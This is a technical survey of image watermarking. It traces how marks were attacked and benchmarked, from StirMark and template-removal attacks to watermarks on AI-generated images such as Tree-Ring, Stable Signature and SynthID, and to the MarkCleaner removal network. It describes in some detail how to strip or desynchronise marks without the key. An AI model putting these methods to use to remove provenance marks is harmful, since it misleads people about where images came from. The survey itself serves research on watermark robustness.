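In tests on three pictures, the mark survived every shear in the StirMark benchmark, including those that usually defeated commercial marks, but it did not survive StirMark's random distortion in any of them. A sharp peak represents a wave that runs evenly across the whole picture. Bending the picture makes the wave's spacing and direction vary from place to place, so the peak spreads out.

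Templates also had a weakness unrelated to bending. The detector doesn't know where the peaks have moved, so it has to find them before it can use the key. The peaks therefore have to stand out from their surroundings, which lets anyone else find them too. *Watermark attacks* (Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and Pun, 1999) outlined an attack based on this, and *The Watermark Template Attack* (Herrigel, Voloshynovskiy and Rytsar, 2001) described it in full.

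The attacker smooths the marked picture and subtracts the smoothed version from it. The difference is mostly fine detail and the mark, and its Fourier transform shows the template as bright points. The attacker reduces each point to the average strength of its neighbours, converts the transform back into a picture, and rotates the picture slightly. The message is still there, but the detector can no longer measure the rotation. The attack requires neither the key nor access to the detector.

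Herrigel and colleagues tried the attack on commercial and academic systems and reported that it succeeded every time, even though some manufacturers had changed their templates between versions. One commercial mark became unreadable in many pictures even without the rotation. The three researchers didn't say how many tests they ran, and they all worked for a company developing a rival kind of mark, but the reason for the weakness is clear enough without their figures.

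Removing the template can even improve the picture. *Attack modelling* (Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues, 2001) gives an example in which removing the template from a Digimarc-marked image raised the PSNR from 34.9 to 39.2 decibels, presumably because the template's peaks accounted for much of the change Digimarc's software had made. The software then failed to find the mark after a small rotation.

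### Repeating the pattern

Martin Kutter's self-referencing marks, which Dugelay and Petitcolas include in their survey, work without a separate template. The embedder repeats the same pattern across the picture in tiles. The detector compares the picture with shifted copies of itself, which is called autocorrelation. When the shift equals the distance between tiles, every tile lands on an identical one and the result peaks. The peaks form a grid whose angle, spacing and skew show how the picture has changed. The detector then straightens the picture, adds the tiles together and reads the message.

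The grid is hard to detect in the raw picture. Suppose the example picture has tiles 64 pixels wide and the detector shifts a copy by that distance. The mark contributes 2 × 2 = 4 at each overlapping pixel, while the products of the picture's own values vary by about 1,600. Summed over the 49,152 overlapping pixels, the peak is only about 0.55 standard deviations high. The detector therefore has to filter out most of the picture first. If it reduces the picture's variation from 40 to 10 without harming the mark, the peak rises to about 8.5 standard deviations.

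Attackers can also detect the repetition, since calculating an autocorrelation requires no key. But the grid of peaks is harder to remove than a few isolated template peaks. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues attacked their own repeating mark by removing its peaks and could still read the mark in all 50 pictures. Removing so many peaks also damaged the pictures more. The designers were testing their own mark, but it makes sense that a signal spread across the whole pattern would be harder to remove.

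A bend spoils the grid much as it smears a template. With the earlier three-pixel bend, the spacing between neighbouring tiles grows by about two pixels on one side of the picture and shrinks by about two on the other. The autocorrelation works only if the tiles line up to within about half a pixel.

### Marks tied to the picture's features

If bending moves the picture's content along with the mark, a detector could use the content to find the mark. Johnson, Duric and Jajodia had used this idea to undo affine changes using the original picture. Dugelay and Petitcolas describe a later method by Franck Davoine and colleagues that divided the original into a mesh of triangles. The detector fits the same mesh to the distorted copy and straightens each triangle separately, so it can correct distortions that vary across the picture. This worked for minor distortions, but with larger ones the program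 matched the wrong parts of the mesh.

A blind detector doesn't have the original mesh, so it would have to build one from distinctive points, such as corners, that it can find again after the distortion. The method can handle bending, but it depends on how reliably the detector finds the same points again. Suppose the whole example mark is laid out in triangles with these points as their corners, and the detector finds 80% of the points again. About half of the triangles (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) still have all three corners, so the expected score falls from 12.8 to about 6.6. If the detector finds only 75% of the points, the score is 5.4, below the threshold of 6. These estimates are optimistic because they ignore any false points the detector picks up.

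### Why local bending was harder

Another approach was to search for the alignment of each small block separately. Dugelay and Petitcolas attribute it to Frank Hartung and colleagues and explain that it is attractive because an attacker who wants to keep the picture looking good can't distort any small area very much. In a block of 10 by 10 pixels, an affine transformation approximates even a complicated bend well.

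Small blocks are hard to align because they contain very little of the mark. At the steepest part of the example bend, a block can be about 27 pixels wide before its edges are half a pixel out of line. When correctly aligned, a block that size has an expected score of only 1.35. If the detector tries shifts of up to three pixels in every direction, it has 49 positions to choose from, and the best of the 48 wrong ones will score about 2.2 on average by chance, so the detector will usually choose a wrong one. A larger block would contain more of the mark, but no single shift would align all of it.

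Better filtering can help here too. Reducing the picture's variation from 40 to 10 would raise the correct score to 5.4 and make the right position easy to recognise. The detector could also exploit the similar movement of neighbouring blocks. So local bending does not make recovery impossible. Dugelay and Petitcolas show a blind detector reading a 32-bit message after StirMark 3.1, a horizontal flip and a three-degree rotation. But this was a single picture, marked with a method from Dugelay's own institute.

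Moulin and Malvar (2002), in *Detection-Theoretic Analysis of Desynchronization Attacks in Watermarking*, calculated how much a changing distortion weakens detection. They measured detectability by deflection, which is the squared difference between the detector's average outputs for marked and unmarked signals, divided by the output's variance. When the attacker delays the whole signal by the same amount, deflection grows with the square of the signal's length N. When the attacker warps the signal, deflection grows only in proportion to N times the warp's coherence time T, which is roughly the length of signal over which the displacement stays nearly constant.

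A simple calculation shows where these rates come from. Divide a signal of N samples into stretches of T samples, each of which stays internally aligned. Correlate each stretch separately, square the results so that they can't cancel out, and add them up. With a mark of strength a and a signal whose standard deviation is σ,

deflection = a⁴NT / 2σ⁴

If the whole signal moves together, T equals N and the deflection grows as N². If the example picture stays aligned only in blocks of 27 by 27 pixels, T falls from 65,536 to 729 and the deflection falls by a factor of 90. This calculation still overstates the detector's performance, because it ignores the difficulty of finding each block's position.

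Moulin and Malvar's rates apply to quadratic detectors, which, like this one, combine products of pairs of samples. They chose these detectors because the ideal test often required too much computation. The conference version of the paper (Moulin, Briassouli and Malvar, 2002) specifies blind detection. In a follow-up, *Detection-theoretic analysis of warping attacks in spread-spectrum watermarking*, Briassouli and Moulin (2003) modelled the unmarked signal as coloured Gaussian noise. Neighbouring samples in this noise are related, but it has none of the sharp edges or objects found in a photograph. The exact rates may therefore not hold for pictures, though the basic disadvantage of a short coherence time should.

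Moulin and Malvar also suggested tracking the warp as it changes, undoing it, and then using an ordinary detector. Baudry, Ngueyen and Maitre (2002) proposed something similar for jitter. They embedded a synchronisation pattern in the picture to estimate the distortion, treating the jitter as a chain of random steps. If such a method works, the detector can again add up the mark across the whole picture. But the detector must be able to find a pattern in the distorted picture, and the template attack had shown that relying on one could be risky.

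### StirMark becomes a benchmark

By 1999 StirMark was also the standard way to measure progress. That January, Kutter and Petitcolas's *Fair evaluation methods for image watermarking systems* proposed a common test for all image watermarks, and StirMark 3.1 automated most of it. The tester embeds an 80-bit message in each picture as strongly as possible without annoying visible effects, runs StirMark, and tries to read the message from every distorted copy. An attempt succeeds only if it recovers the whole message. Each type of distortion gets a score out of 20 based on these successes, and the final score is the average across types.

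Petitcolas and Anderson used the same tests with a simpler quality rule, a PSNR above 38 decibels. The table shows some of both papers' results for three systems, as the percentage of attempts in which the mark survived. SureSign's results are less comparable because the testers couldn't adjust the strength of its mark.

| | Digimarc | University of Geneva | SureSign |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 65 | 52 | 87 |
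| Scaling | 81 | 81 | 97 |
| Cropping | 100 | 81 | 94 |
| Rotation, then cropping | 95 | 74 | 37 |
| Horizontal shearing | 50 | 13 | 42 |
| Removing rows and columns | 100 | 69 | 89 |
| Random geometric distortion | 17 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over eight types of distortion, the full results give Digimarc about 15.5 out of 20, SureSign 13.9 and Geneva 12.3. SureSign's score is respectable even though it did not survive the attack that had made StirMark famous. A mark that always failed that attack but passed every other test would still score 17.5.

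The averages favor marks that resist everyday handling. Owners had good reason to want this, since most people who rotate or compress a picture aren't trying to remove its mark. A pass meant that the mark had survived a particular distortion, at a particular strength, in a handful of pictures. A pass on the random distortion was weaker evidence, because another random draw might have produced a different result. For systematic measurements, the StirMark manual advised repeating the attack with different random seeds, for instance a hundred, but the standard tests didn't do this.

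The score also left out false positives. A detector that searched billions of alignments could gain points for every mark it recovered and lose none for false alarms in unmarked pictures. Kutter and Petitcolas recommended that researchers plot detection rates against false-positive rates, but their benchmark for commercial products produced a single number from marked pictures alone.

StirMark's largest gap was that its distortions were not tailored to how each mark worked. Herrigel and colleagues reported that three of the best-scoring schemes used templates, and argued that their own attack seriously undermined those scores. Failing StirMark was stronger evidence than passing it, because the owner had a problem if even one distortion hid the mark and left the picture looking good.

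### How far marks had improved

By 2001 Voloshynovskiy and colleagues considered resistance to global affine changes "more or less a solved issue", but wrote that local random distortion remained an open problem for almost all techniques. They proposed a second benchmark with attacks that used knowledge of how watermarks worked, including template removal and several that estimated the watermark or the original picture. One test filtered out part of the watermark and then applied StirMark's random bending.

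They tested two commercial products and a method by Pereira, a member of their group. Out of a possible 6, the products scored 0.79 and 1.75, and Pereira's method scored 3.52. All three scored zero both for template removal followed by a small rotation and for filtering followed by bending. Marks that resisted many ordinary changes could therefore still fail completely against an attacker without the key. However, the scores are averages from only five pictures, and filtering and bending were tested together, so the results don't show how the marks would have done against bending alone.

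Later benchmarks added more of these attacks. In *Benchmarking of Image Watermarking Algorithms for Digital Rights Management*, Macq, Dittmann and Delp (2007, first published in 2004) described Checkmark, which included all of StirMark 3.1's tests and added template removal and more kinds of warping. Another benchmark, Optimark, measured false positives. The three researchers still considered efficient benchmarking an open problem and wanted tests to reflect how people would use each mark. In a digital cinema, for example, the mark has to survive someone filming the screen from the back of the room, which distorts the picture badly. But the detector doesn't have to be blind, because the film's owner has the original for comparison.

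Misalignment remained a problem for blind detectors. *Channel model for watermarks subject to desynchronization attacks*, a 2002 conference paper, still listed resistance to attacks such as StirMark's bending among the most important practical problems. In 2008, D'Angelo, Barni and Merhav wrote in *Stochastic Image Warping for Improved Watermark Desynchronization* that weakness against misalignment was still holding back the use of watermarks in real applications.

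## How AI image generators mark their output

StirMark-era designers chose their patterns by hand and then added methods for realigning them. To mark AI-generated images, designers usually train neural networks to write and read the mark, or hide it in the random noise from which the generator builds the picture. Both newer approaches can make a detector rely less on finding a pattern in an exact position, though neither removes that dependence.

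### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the current image generators discussed here are diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. Developers train one by adding random noise to pictures and adjusting a neural network until it estimates the noise well. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, often over about 50 steps, while a text prompt steers the estimates.

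Removing noise from every pixel would take too much computation, so Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent image. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, while its latent image contains 16,384, in four grids of 64 by 64. Each cell of a grid corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels. When the noise is gone, another network, the image decoder, turns the latent image into pixels.

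With a common method called DDIM, the steps add no randomness, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. A program can also run the steps backwards to estimate the starting noise from a finished picture. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) explains that this inversion assumes neighbouring steps change the image by about the same amount. The estimate is approximate, but it works well enough even when the person checking the picture doesn't know the prompt.

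### Marks written and read by trained networks

The simplest place to add a mark is the finished picture, as in the 1990s. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, did this with two networks trained together. The embedding network takes a picture and a message and returns a slightly altered picture. The reading network takes that picture and estimates each bit. A third network tries to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. Training adjusts the first two networks to reduce

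message error + 0.7 × change to the picture + 0.001 × success of the third network

The researchers distorted the picture after embedding the mark and before reading it, for instance by cropping the picture or compressing it with JPEG. Training could then reduce the message error only by finding a mark that survived. This training depends on calculating how a tiny change in the marked picture would affect the error, but JPEG's rounding obscures that effect. The researchers therefore trained with a smoother imitation of JPEG that discarded fine detail.

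Networks trained without distortions correctly decoded 50% of the bits from cropped or JPEG-compressed images, no better than guessing. Training on simulated JPEG compression raised accuracy under real JPEG compression to 85%. At that rate, if errors are independent, all 30 bits of the message would be correct in fewer than 1% of images.

Zhu and colleagues also compared their networks with Digimarc's software. When a crop kept a tenth of the picture, their networks read at least 95% of the bits, while Digimarc's reader failed on all ten pictures tested. Digimarc did better against blurring and compression. The networks had an advantage in this comparison because the pair trained on all the distortions changed the picture's brightness much more than Digimarc did, with a PSNR of 33.6 decibels against 62.1.

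The networks' design also makes position matter less. The embedding network receives the whole message at every point in the picture. The reading network applies the same small filters everywhere and averages the results, so shifting the picture should make little difference. Rotation and resizing are harder to handle because they change the pattern that each filter receives. Zhu and colleagues left geometric distortions to future work.

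These networks have no separate key, but their trained weights act much like one. In a version built for secret messages, a program that detects hidden data picked out marked pictures 98% of the time when it could use the actual embedding network, but did no better than chance when it had only similar networks trained from different random starting points.

In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) wanted people to be able to photograph a printed picture and follow a link hidden in it, so they had to deal with misalignment. During training, they moved each corner of a 400-pixel-wide picture by up to 40 pixels, then added blur, colour changes, noise and JPEG compression. The corner movements were in effect those of StirMark's first version, at about five times the strength.

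They showed how much this mattered by training the same networks on different sets of distortions and testing them on prints photographed with a phone:

| Distortions used in training | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Noise, colour changes and JPEG only | 51% |
| Moved corners and blur only | 89% |
| All | 99% |

The researchers had cropped and straightened these photographs before the networks read them. The network trained only on noise, colour and compression still did no better than guessing, because of the blur and the small misalignment that remained. For everyday use, Tancik and colleagues added another network that finds the printed picture in a photograph and straightens it. They noticed that the embedding network had begun adding patterns along the picture's edges, perhaps to help the reading network locate the picture. Pereira and Pun had added their template peaks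 for the same purpose. Tancik and colleagues reduced the edge patterns because they were distracting.

This robustness made the mark more visible. With a 100-bit message, the average PSNR was 28.5 decibels, which means a typical change of nearly 10 brightness levels, compared with 2 in the earlier example. With 200 bits, the average PSNR fell to 21.8 decibels.

### SynthID-Image

Google uses a trained mark of this type on all the images its AI models generate. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues report in *SynthID-Image* (2025) that Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames with it. Google adds the mark after generation so that one system can cover all its models, including future ones. A mark tied to one generator would need a new detector whenever the generator changed.

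The training goal can be written as a formula. Let f be the embedding network, g the detector, x a picture and τ a random distortion. Training looks for the f and g that minimise the average of

error(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + error(g(τ(x)), unmarked)

while keeping the visible difference between x and f(x) below a limit. The average runs over many pictures and distortions. After training, the developers set the detector's threshold using real unmarked pictures, so they don't have to assume that scores follow a normal distribution. SynthID detects the mark separately from reading its message, which in the version offered to partners, SynthID-O, is 136 bits long.

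Good average performance across distortions is a weaker goal than resistance to an attacker, who can choose whichever distortion works best. Gowal and colleagues write that training against the worst case remains largely unsolved, so they aim to make attacks difficult and resource-intensive for someone without access to the networks.

Unlike a fixed pattern, SynthID's mark also depends on the picture's content. Training penalises marks that still work when moved to another picture, which makes forgery harder. This should also make the mark harder to recover by comparing many marked pictures, though that was not the stated purpose. The detector is easier to change than the mark. Google can retrain the detector to handle a new distortion and use it on pictures already in circulation, but it has to keep supporting every version of the mark it has released.

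The developers tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 distortions, including rotations, flips, filters, noise, compression and combinations of these. They limited the strength of each distortion so that human raters still considered the picture reasonably good and its meaning unchanged. In one test they chose strengths at random within those limits, and in another, which they call "worst", they used the most severe strengths allowed. They did not search for the combination of distortions that would most impair detection.

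### A mark built into the image decoder

A company that releases its generator's code can't rely on a watermark added after an image is generated. Users of the open-source Stable Diffusion could turn its watermark off by disabling one line of code. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) built the watermark into the image decoder, so every picture the generator produces contains it.

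"The Stable Signature" trains embedding and reading networks much like HiDDeN's, then discards the embedding network. It adjusts the image generator's decoder until the reading network finds the same 48-bit signature in every picture the decoder produces, while a penalty keeps the pictures looking like those of the original decoder. This adjustment takes about a minute on one graphics processor and uses fewer than 500 training pictures. A company can repeat it with a different signature for each customer.

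The detector counts how many of the 48 bits match the signature. If the bits from unmarked pictures were independent coin flips, 41 or more would match about three times in ten million. In practice they weren't, since one bit came out as 1 for 95% of unmarked pictures before correction, and the most biased bit still did for 68% afterward. The calculated false-positive rate is therefore an approximation, although the researchers found it close in their own checks. Comparing a picture with 1,000 customers' signatures makes a chance match more likely, so they raise the threshold to 44, as a detector must when it searches many alignments.

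Fernandez and colleagues also tested the effect of training on distortions by training small 16-bit readers with and without them. After a 90-degree rotation, bit accuracy was 56% without distortion training and 99% with it. After JPEG compression at quality 50, it was 50% without and 90% with. Both versions read every bit from a crop that kept a tenth of the picture. HiDDeN's networks trained without distortions had failed completely on crops, but those crops kept only 3.5% of the picture, and the networks differed in other ways.

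The 99% for rotation doesn't show that the full 48-bit mark survives rotation. The standard training for that mark included crops, resizing and JPEG compression, but neither the training nor the main tests included rotations. A 90-degree turn also moves pixels without interpolation, and Gowal and colleagues warn that neural networks may handle such turns better than small rotations.

### Tree-Ring: a pattern in the starting noise

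Wen and colleagues add the mark before the image is generated, by choosing starting noise whose Fourier transform contains a secret pattern in a disc around the centre, where the lowest frequencies are. In the version they recommend, the pattern consists of rings, each with a single random value. The generator then runs as usual.

The detector runs the generator backwards, takes the Fourier transform of the estimated starting noise, and measures its average distance from the key:

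d = (1/|M|) Σ |k<sub>i</sub> − F<sub>i</sub>|

Here M is the set of about 300 points in the disc, k<sub>i</sub> is the key's value at point i, and F<sub>i</sub> is the value recovered from the picture. The detector reports a mark when d falls below a threshold.

Someone who knows the key can't simply subtract the pattern, as they could with a spread-spectrum mark, because a Tree-Ring picture has no unmarked original. Different starting noise produces a different picture, so a mark in that noise affects how the whole scene is laid out. Blurring or compressing the finished picture leaves that layout mostly intact, which helps explain why the mark withstands them so well. But the mark leaves a trace in the pixels. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) found a faint ripple that was the same across marked pictures.

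The Fourier transform rotates with the picture, as in Ó Ruanaidh and Pun's method, but a ring looks the same when rotated about its centre. Wen and colleagues found that this resistance to rotation carries over to the recovered starting noise to a useful extent, even though the generator is not built to preserve it.

A shift multiplies each value in the transform by a factor that depends on the frequency, although Wen and colleagues say the factor is the same for every value. A sideways shift of 24 pixels moves the latent image by three cells. At the edge of the disc, where a wave repeats ten times across 64 cells, this changes the phase by 3 × 10/64 × 360, or about 169 degrees, which almost reverses the value's sign. The distance formula compares phase as well as magnitude, so a larger shift can hide a ring pattern. A key made entirely of zeros avoids this, because zero stays zero when multiplied,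 but then every owner has the same key. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) points out that even with rings, a detector can tell only a small number of keys apart.

Most of the published results use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked picture scores better than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. The ring version had an average AUC of 0.975, but its average TPR at 1% FPR was only 69%. The 69% includes undistorted pictures, all of which it detected, and the average for the six distortions alone is about 64%. The result for rotation may also be fragile. The ring version scored 0.935, but a reimplementation in *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) scored 0.463, even though it nearly matched the original on undistorted and blurred pictures.

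### Gaussian Shading and pseudorandom codes

Tree-Ring's pattern makes the starting noise slightly unusual. *Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a mark that keeps the noise's normal distribution exactly. Encrypting the message with a secret key turns it into bits that look like coin flips. In the simplest version, each bit sets the sign of one number in the starting noise, and the number's size is random as usual.

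The 16,384 numbers hold 64 copies of a 256-bit message. To read it, the detector estimates the starting noise, converts the signs back into bits, decrypts them and takes a majority vote among the copies of each bit. The vote corrects most of the errors caused by a poor estimate. If 30% of the signs are wrong, fewer than one message bit in a thousand comes out wrong. At 40%, about one in twenty does.

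Although the mark shapes the whole picture, the detector can read it only if the picture is aligned with the key. The key assigns an encryption bit to each position, much as the old correlation detector assigned a +1 or −1 to each pixel. If someone shifts the picture by eight pixels, the latent image moves by about one cell, and the detector decrypts each bit with the key bit for a neighbouring position. Each of the 64 copies is then as likely to be wrong as right, so the vote doesn't help.

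Yang and colleagues prove that nobody without the key can feasibly tell a marked picture from an unmarked one, provided the encryption is secure. The proof holds only if the operator encrypts the message differently for each picture. Otherwise, every picture carrying the same message starts with the same arrangement of positive and negative numbers, and someone with many pictures could notice the repetition.

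A pseudorandom code avoids this by producing a different string of bits each time. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), by Christ and Gunn, introduced these codes to replace the randomness a generator uses. The strings look random to anyone without the key, but a program with the key can recognise them even after some bits have changed. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) in effect treats the generator as a noisy channel that takes in random bits and passes on a damaged copy.

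A detector can use hidden parity checks to recognize a marked picture. Suppose the key lists 10,000 groups of three positions, and every embedded string has an even number of 1s in each group. If the detector recovers 20% of the bits wrongly, each group still passes about 61% of the time, because the count stays even when none or two of its bits change. A marked picture therefore passes about 6,080 checks, while an unmarked one passes about 5,000, give or take 50, so the two are easy to tell apart. But because the key lists positions, moving the bits to other positions brings the expected number back to 5,000.

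Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, use such a code to choose Stable Diffusion's starting noise. They claim that no efficient program without the key can distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones, even after many queries. This claim rests on cryptographic assumptions. It concerns the mark's secrecy, which doesn't by itself guarantee that the mark survives an attack.

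### What the designers tested

The table shows the main tests the designers reported for their own marks. The results use different measures, so they don't rank the marks.

| Mark | Distortions and strengths | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | Crop to 3.5% of the picture; blur; JPEG quality 50; restoring original pixels outside a square covering 30% of the picture | 85% of bits correct after JPEG; 94% after restoring pixels |
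| StegaStamp | Printing or displaying, then photographing, with 18 combinations of equipment | 98.7% of bits correct in 1,890 photographs |
| SynthID-O | 30 distortions, at random strengths and at the most severe | 99.98% and 99.72% of pictures detected at 0.1% FPR |
| Stable Signature | Crop to 10% of the picture; JPEG quality 50; halving the area by cropping, brightening by 1.5 and JPEG quality 80 | 95%, 88% and 92% of bits correct |
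| Tree-Ring, ring version | 75-degree rotation; JPEG quality 25; 75% crop and rescaling; blur; noise; brightness up to six times higher | AUC between 0.935 and 0.999 for each |
| Gaussian Shading | Strong noise and other processing | Over 99% of pictures detected; over 97% of bits correct |
| Pseudorandom code | Removal attacks known in 2024 | 512 bits read reliably; no removal without significant loss of quality |

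These claims rest on much more evidence than those of the 1990s. Several tests used a thousand or more images, and researchers now often report false-positive rates.

Bit accuracy, however, is a more lenient measure than the StirMark benchmark's, which requires the reader to recover the whole message. If Stable Signature reads 92% of its 48 bits correctly and the errors are independent, it recovers the whole signature in only about 2% of pictures. Its detector can still recognise most of these pictures as marked, because it needs only 41 matching bits. But a company that wanted to read an unknown message would have to use some of the bits for error correction.

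Watermark designers still choose most of their own tests. Gowal and colleagues complain that there is little agreement on which distortions to include, and that researchers often test each one at a single strength. They point out that Gaussian Shading's tests omit rotations and flips. The tests published with HiDDeN, StegaStamp, Stable Signature and Tree-Ring don't include the smooth random bending of StirMark 2.2.

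## What geometric distortion does to marks on AI-generated images

In *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Tree-Ring and RingID, a later mark that also hides rings in the Fourier transform of the starting noise. They marked 1,000 AI-generated pictures with each and ran the StirMark 3.1 tests on them, including random bending, the kind of distortion that defeated all six products in 1998. The table gives the percentage of marked pictures that the detector still found at a 1% false-positive rate.

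| StirMark test | Tree-Ring | RingID |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality 10 | 93.6 | 100 |
| Random bending | 99.9 | 100 |
| Shearing by 5% in both directions | 99.6 | 100 |
| Rotation by 2 degrees | 100 | 100 |
| Rotation by 5 degrees | 55.0 | 60.5 |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 29.3 | 0.8 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 99.5 | 100 |
| Cropping 5% | 100 | 100 |
| Cropping 10% | 10.7 | 10.3 |

StirMark's bending had almost no effect. Cropping 10% of the picture, which few viewers would notice without the original for comparison, hid about nine in ten marks, and rotating it by five degrees hid nearly half. Misalignment can still defeat these marks, but it takes a larger movement than StirMark's bend.

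### How a shift changes Tree-Ring's pattern

Tree-Ring's pattern occupies the lowest frequencies of the starting noise, so it consists of long waves. The shortest repeats about ten times across the picture, which makes it about 51 pixels long in a picture 512 pixels wide. Shifting the picture changes each wave's phase but not its strength. A 7-pixel shift changes the phase of the shortest wave by 49 degrees, or 7/51 of its length, but changes the phase of a wave that spans the whole picture by only 5 degrees.

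Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *MarkCleaner*, calculate how much this adds to the distance that the detector measures. If a wave has the right strength |k| but its phase is off by Φ, the error is

2|k| sin(Φ/2)

Averaged over Tree-Ring's disc of frequencies, this is about 36% of a wave's strength for a 7-pixel shift and 94% for a 20-pixel shift. The image encoder also adds some error, because after a 7-pixel shift each 8-by-8 block it compresses contains a slightly different piece of the picture.

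The formula also suggests why StirMark's bend had so little effect. A bend that shifts the image by three pixels, as in the earlier example, changes the phase of the shortest wave by at most 21 degrees. By contrast, a correlation detector lost the pixel-by-pixel patterns of the 1990s after a shift of only half a pixel.

Kong and colleagues tested a larger movement, shifting 1,000 images with Tree-Ring marks by 7 pixels and rotating them by 5 degrees. Detection fell from 100% to 60%. They treat this as evidence that the mark depends on phase, but they don't report the effects of the shift and the rotation separately, and Yeh and colleagues measured a similar fall with a 5-degree rotation alone.

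Even that fall may not come from the rotation itself. StirMark trims the blank corners off a rotated picture, and the detector then has to enlarge what remains to the standard size. Enlarging a picture lengthens its waves, which moves Tree-Ring's rings towards the centre of the Fourier map. If StirMark's crops remove a percentage of the width and height, a 5% crop moves the outermost ring from 10 to 9.5, which the mark survived, and a 10% crop moves it to 9, where the detector compares it with the next ring's value. Trimming the corners after a five-degree rotation removes about 8% of the width, which is between the two crops, and the detection rate is also between theirs. A 90-degree rotation needs no trimming, and both marks survived it almost perfectly.

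Kong and colleagues calculate that a shift of 8 pixels or a rotation of 3.6 degrees should reliably make detection fail. Their calculation uses a disc with a radius of 16, while Tree-Ring's usual disc of about 300 points has a radius of about 10. With the smaller disc, the same formulas give 13 pixels and 5.7 degrees. The rotation calculation also assumes that neighbouring points in the pattern have unrelated values, which is not true of points on the same ring.

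### Twelve marks under the same distortions

In their main experiment, Kong and colleagues tested twelve marks against JPEG compression at quality 20, rotation by 15 degrees, a shift of 20 pixels, and a crop to 0.8 of the original size followed by rescaling. The table gives the percentage of marked pictures detected at a 1% false-positive rate, rounded to whole numbers.

| Mark | Where the designers put it | Undistorted | JPEG | Rotation | Shift | Crop |
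|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDct | Finished picture | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SSL | Finished picture | 100 | 24 | 97 | 98 | 93 |
| WOFA | Finished picture | 98 | 4 | 99 | 82 | 80 |
| StegaStamp | Finished picture | 100 | 100 | 0 | 26 | 3 |
| VINE | Finished picture | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stable Signature | Image decoder | 100 | 78 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gaussian Shading | Starting noise | 100 | 100 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
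| T2SMark | Starting noise | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree-Ring | Starting noise | 94 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RingID | Starting noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| HSTR | Starting noise | 100 | 98 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| HSQR | Starting noise | 100 | 100 | 6 | 6 | 15 |

Six marks show the same weakness as EIKONAmark in 1998, which withstood severe compression but failed every geometric test. StegaStamp, VINE, Gaussian Shading, T2SMark, HSTR and HSQR each survived JPEG in at least 98% of pictures, but were detectable in no more than 26% after any geometric distortion. RingID showed the same pattern for shifting and cropping but not for rotation. The six include both marks added to finished pictures and marks in the starting noise, so moving the mark into the noise did not solve the problem.

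SSL, WOFA and Stable Signature survived rotation in at least 97% of images and generally did well against shifts and crops, but compression damaged them more. SSL and WOFA were of little use after JPEG compression at quality 20. SSL hides its message in the response of an image-recognition network, and its designers and WOFA's both trained or chose their methods with robustness in mind.

The distortions in this table are easier to see than StirMark's were. Viewers would notice a picture tilted by 15 degrees, so the zeros for rotation alone do not show that an attacker could defeat the mark without anyone noticing. A 20-pixel shift is less obvious, especially if the attacker crops out the blank strip it leaves. JPEG compression at quality 20 is also harsh, and SSL and WOFA would do better under milder compression.

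Whether Stable Signature survives rotation also depends on the threshold. Its detector read 81% of the bits correctly, or about 39 of 48. At a 1% false-positive rate, 33 matching bits are enough, so nearly every rotated image is detected. With its designers' stricter threshold of 41 bits, only about three in ten would be detected, if errors are independent.

The Tree-Ring row needs more caution than the others. Kong and colleagues report 94% detection of undistorted pictures in this table but 100% in the figure that accompanies the 7-pixel test. Yeh and colleagues detected 99.7% of Tree-Ring pictures after JPEG compression at quality 20 and 42% after a 15-degree rotation. The table gives 8% and 0% for the same distortions. The JPEG gap is too large for ordinary variation between pictures, and Kong and colleagues may have set up the detector differently for the table.

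The two studies also differ on RingID. It survived a 15-degree rotation in every picture in the table but in only 11% of those that Yeh and colleagues put through StirMark. StirMark's trimming could explain the difference. Removing the corners after a 15-degree rotation cuts off about 18% of the width, and RingID failed in both studies when the researchers cropped about that much without rotating the picture.

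Kong and colleagues then trained a network, MarkCleaner, to redraw a picture with its contents slightly displaced. It needs only a single marked picture, without the key or access to the detector, and takes about a fifth of a second. Average detection across the twelve marks fell to 1.4%. The displacement was essential to the attack. When they trained an otherwise identical version on undisplaced pictures, the marks in that test survived in every picture.

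MarkCleaner's redrawn pictures look better to a viewer than their PSNR scores suggest, because any displacement lowers PSNR. The average was 16.5 decibels measured directly and 25.3 after the researchers realigned the pictures. Even after realignment, the typical error was about 14 brightness levels, so MarkCleaner changes more than position. StirMark kept most of the original detail by resampling the picture instead of redrawing it.

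### Cropping and the limit at half the bits

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tests the pseudorandom-code mark by Gunn and colleagues, which is not among the twelve. It also proves a limit on how much damage any such code can withstand.

The proof shows that a detector cannot recognise a marked string after someone has randomly changed about half its bits if it also almost never reports a mark in a random string. Suppose an attacker replaces each bit of a marked string with the result of a fair coin toss. In a string of 16,384 bits, this changes about half of them, or 8,192, give or take 64, so the detector should recognise the result as marked. But the result is also a random string that retains nothing of the original, so the detector should reject it.

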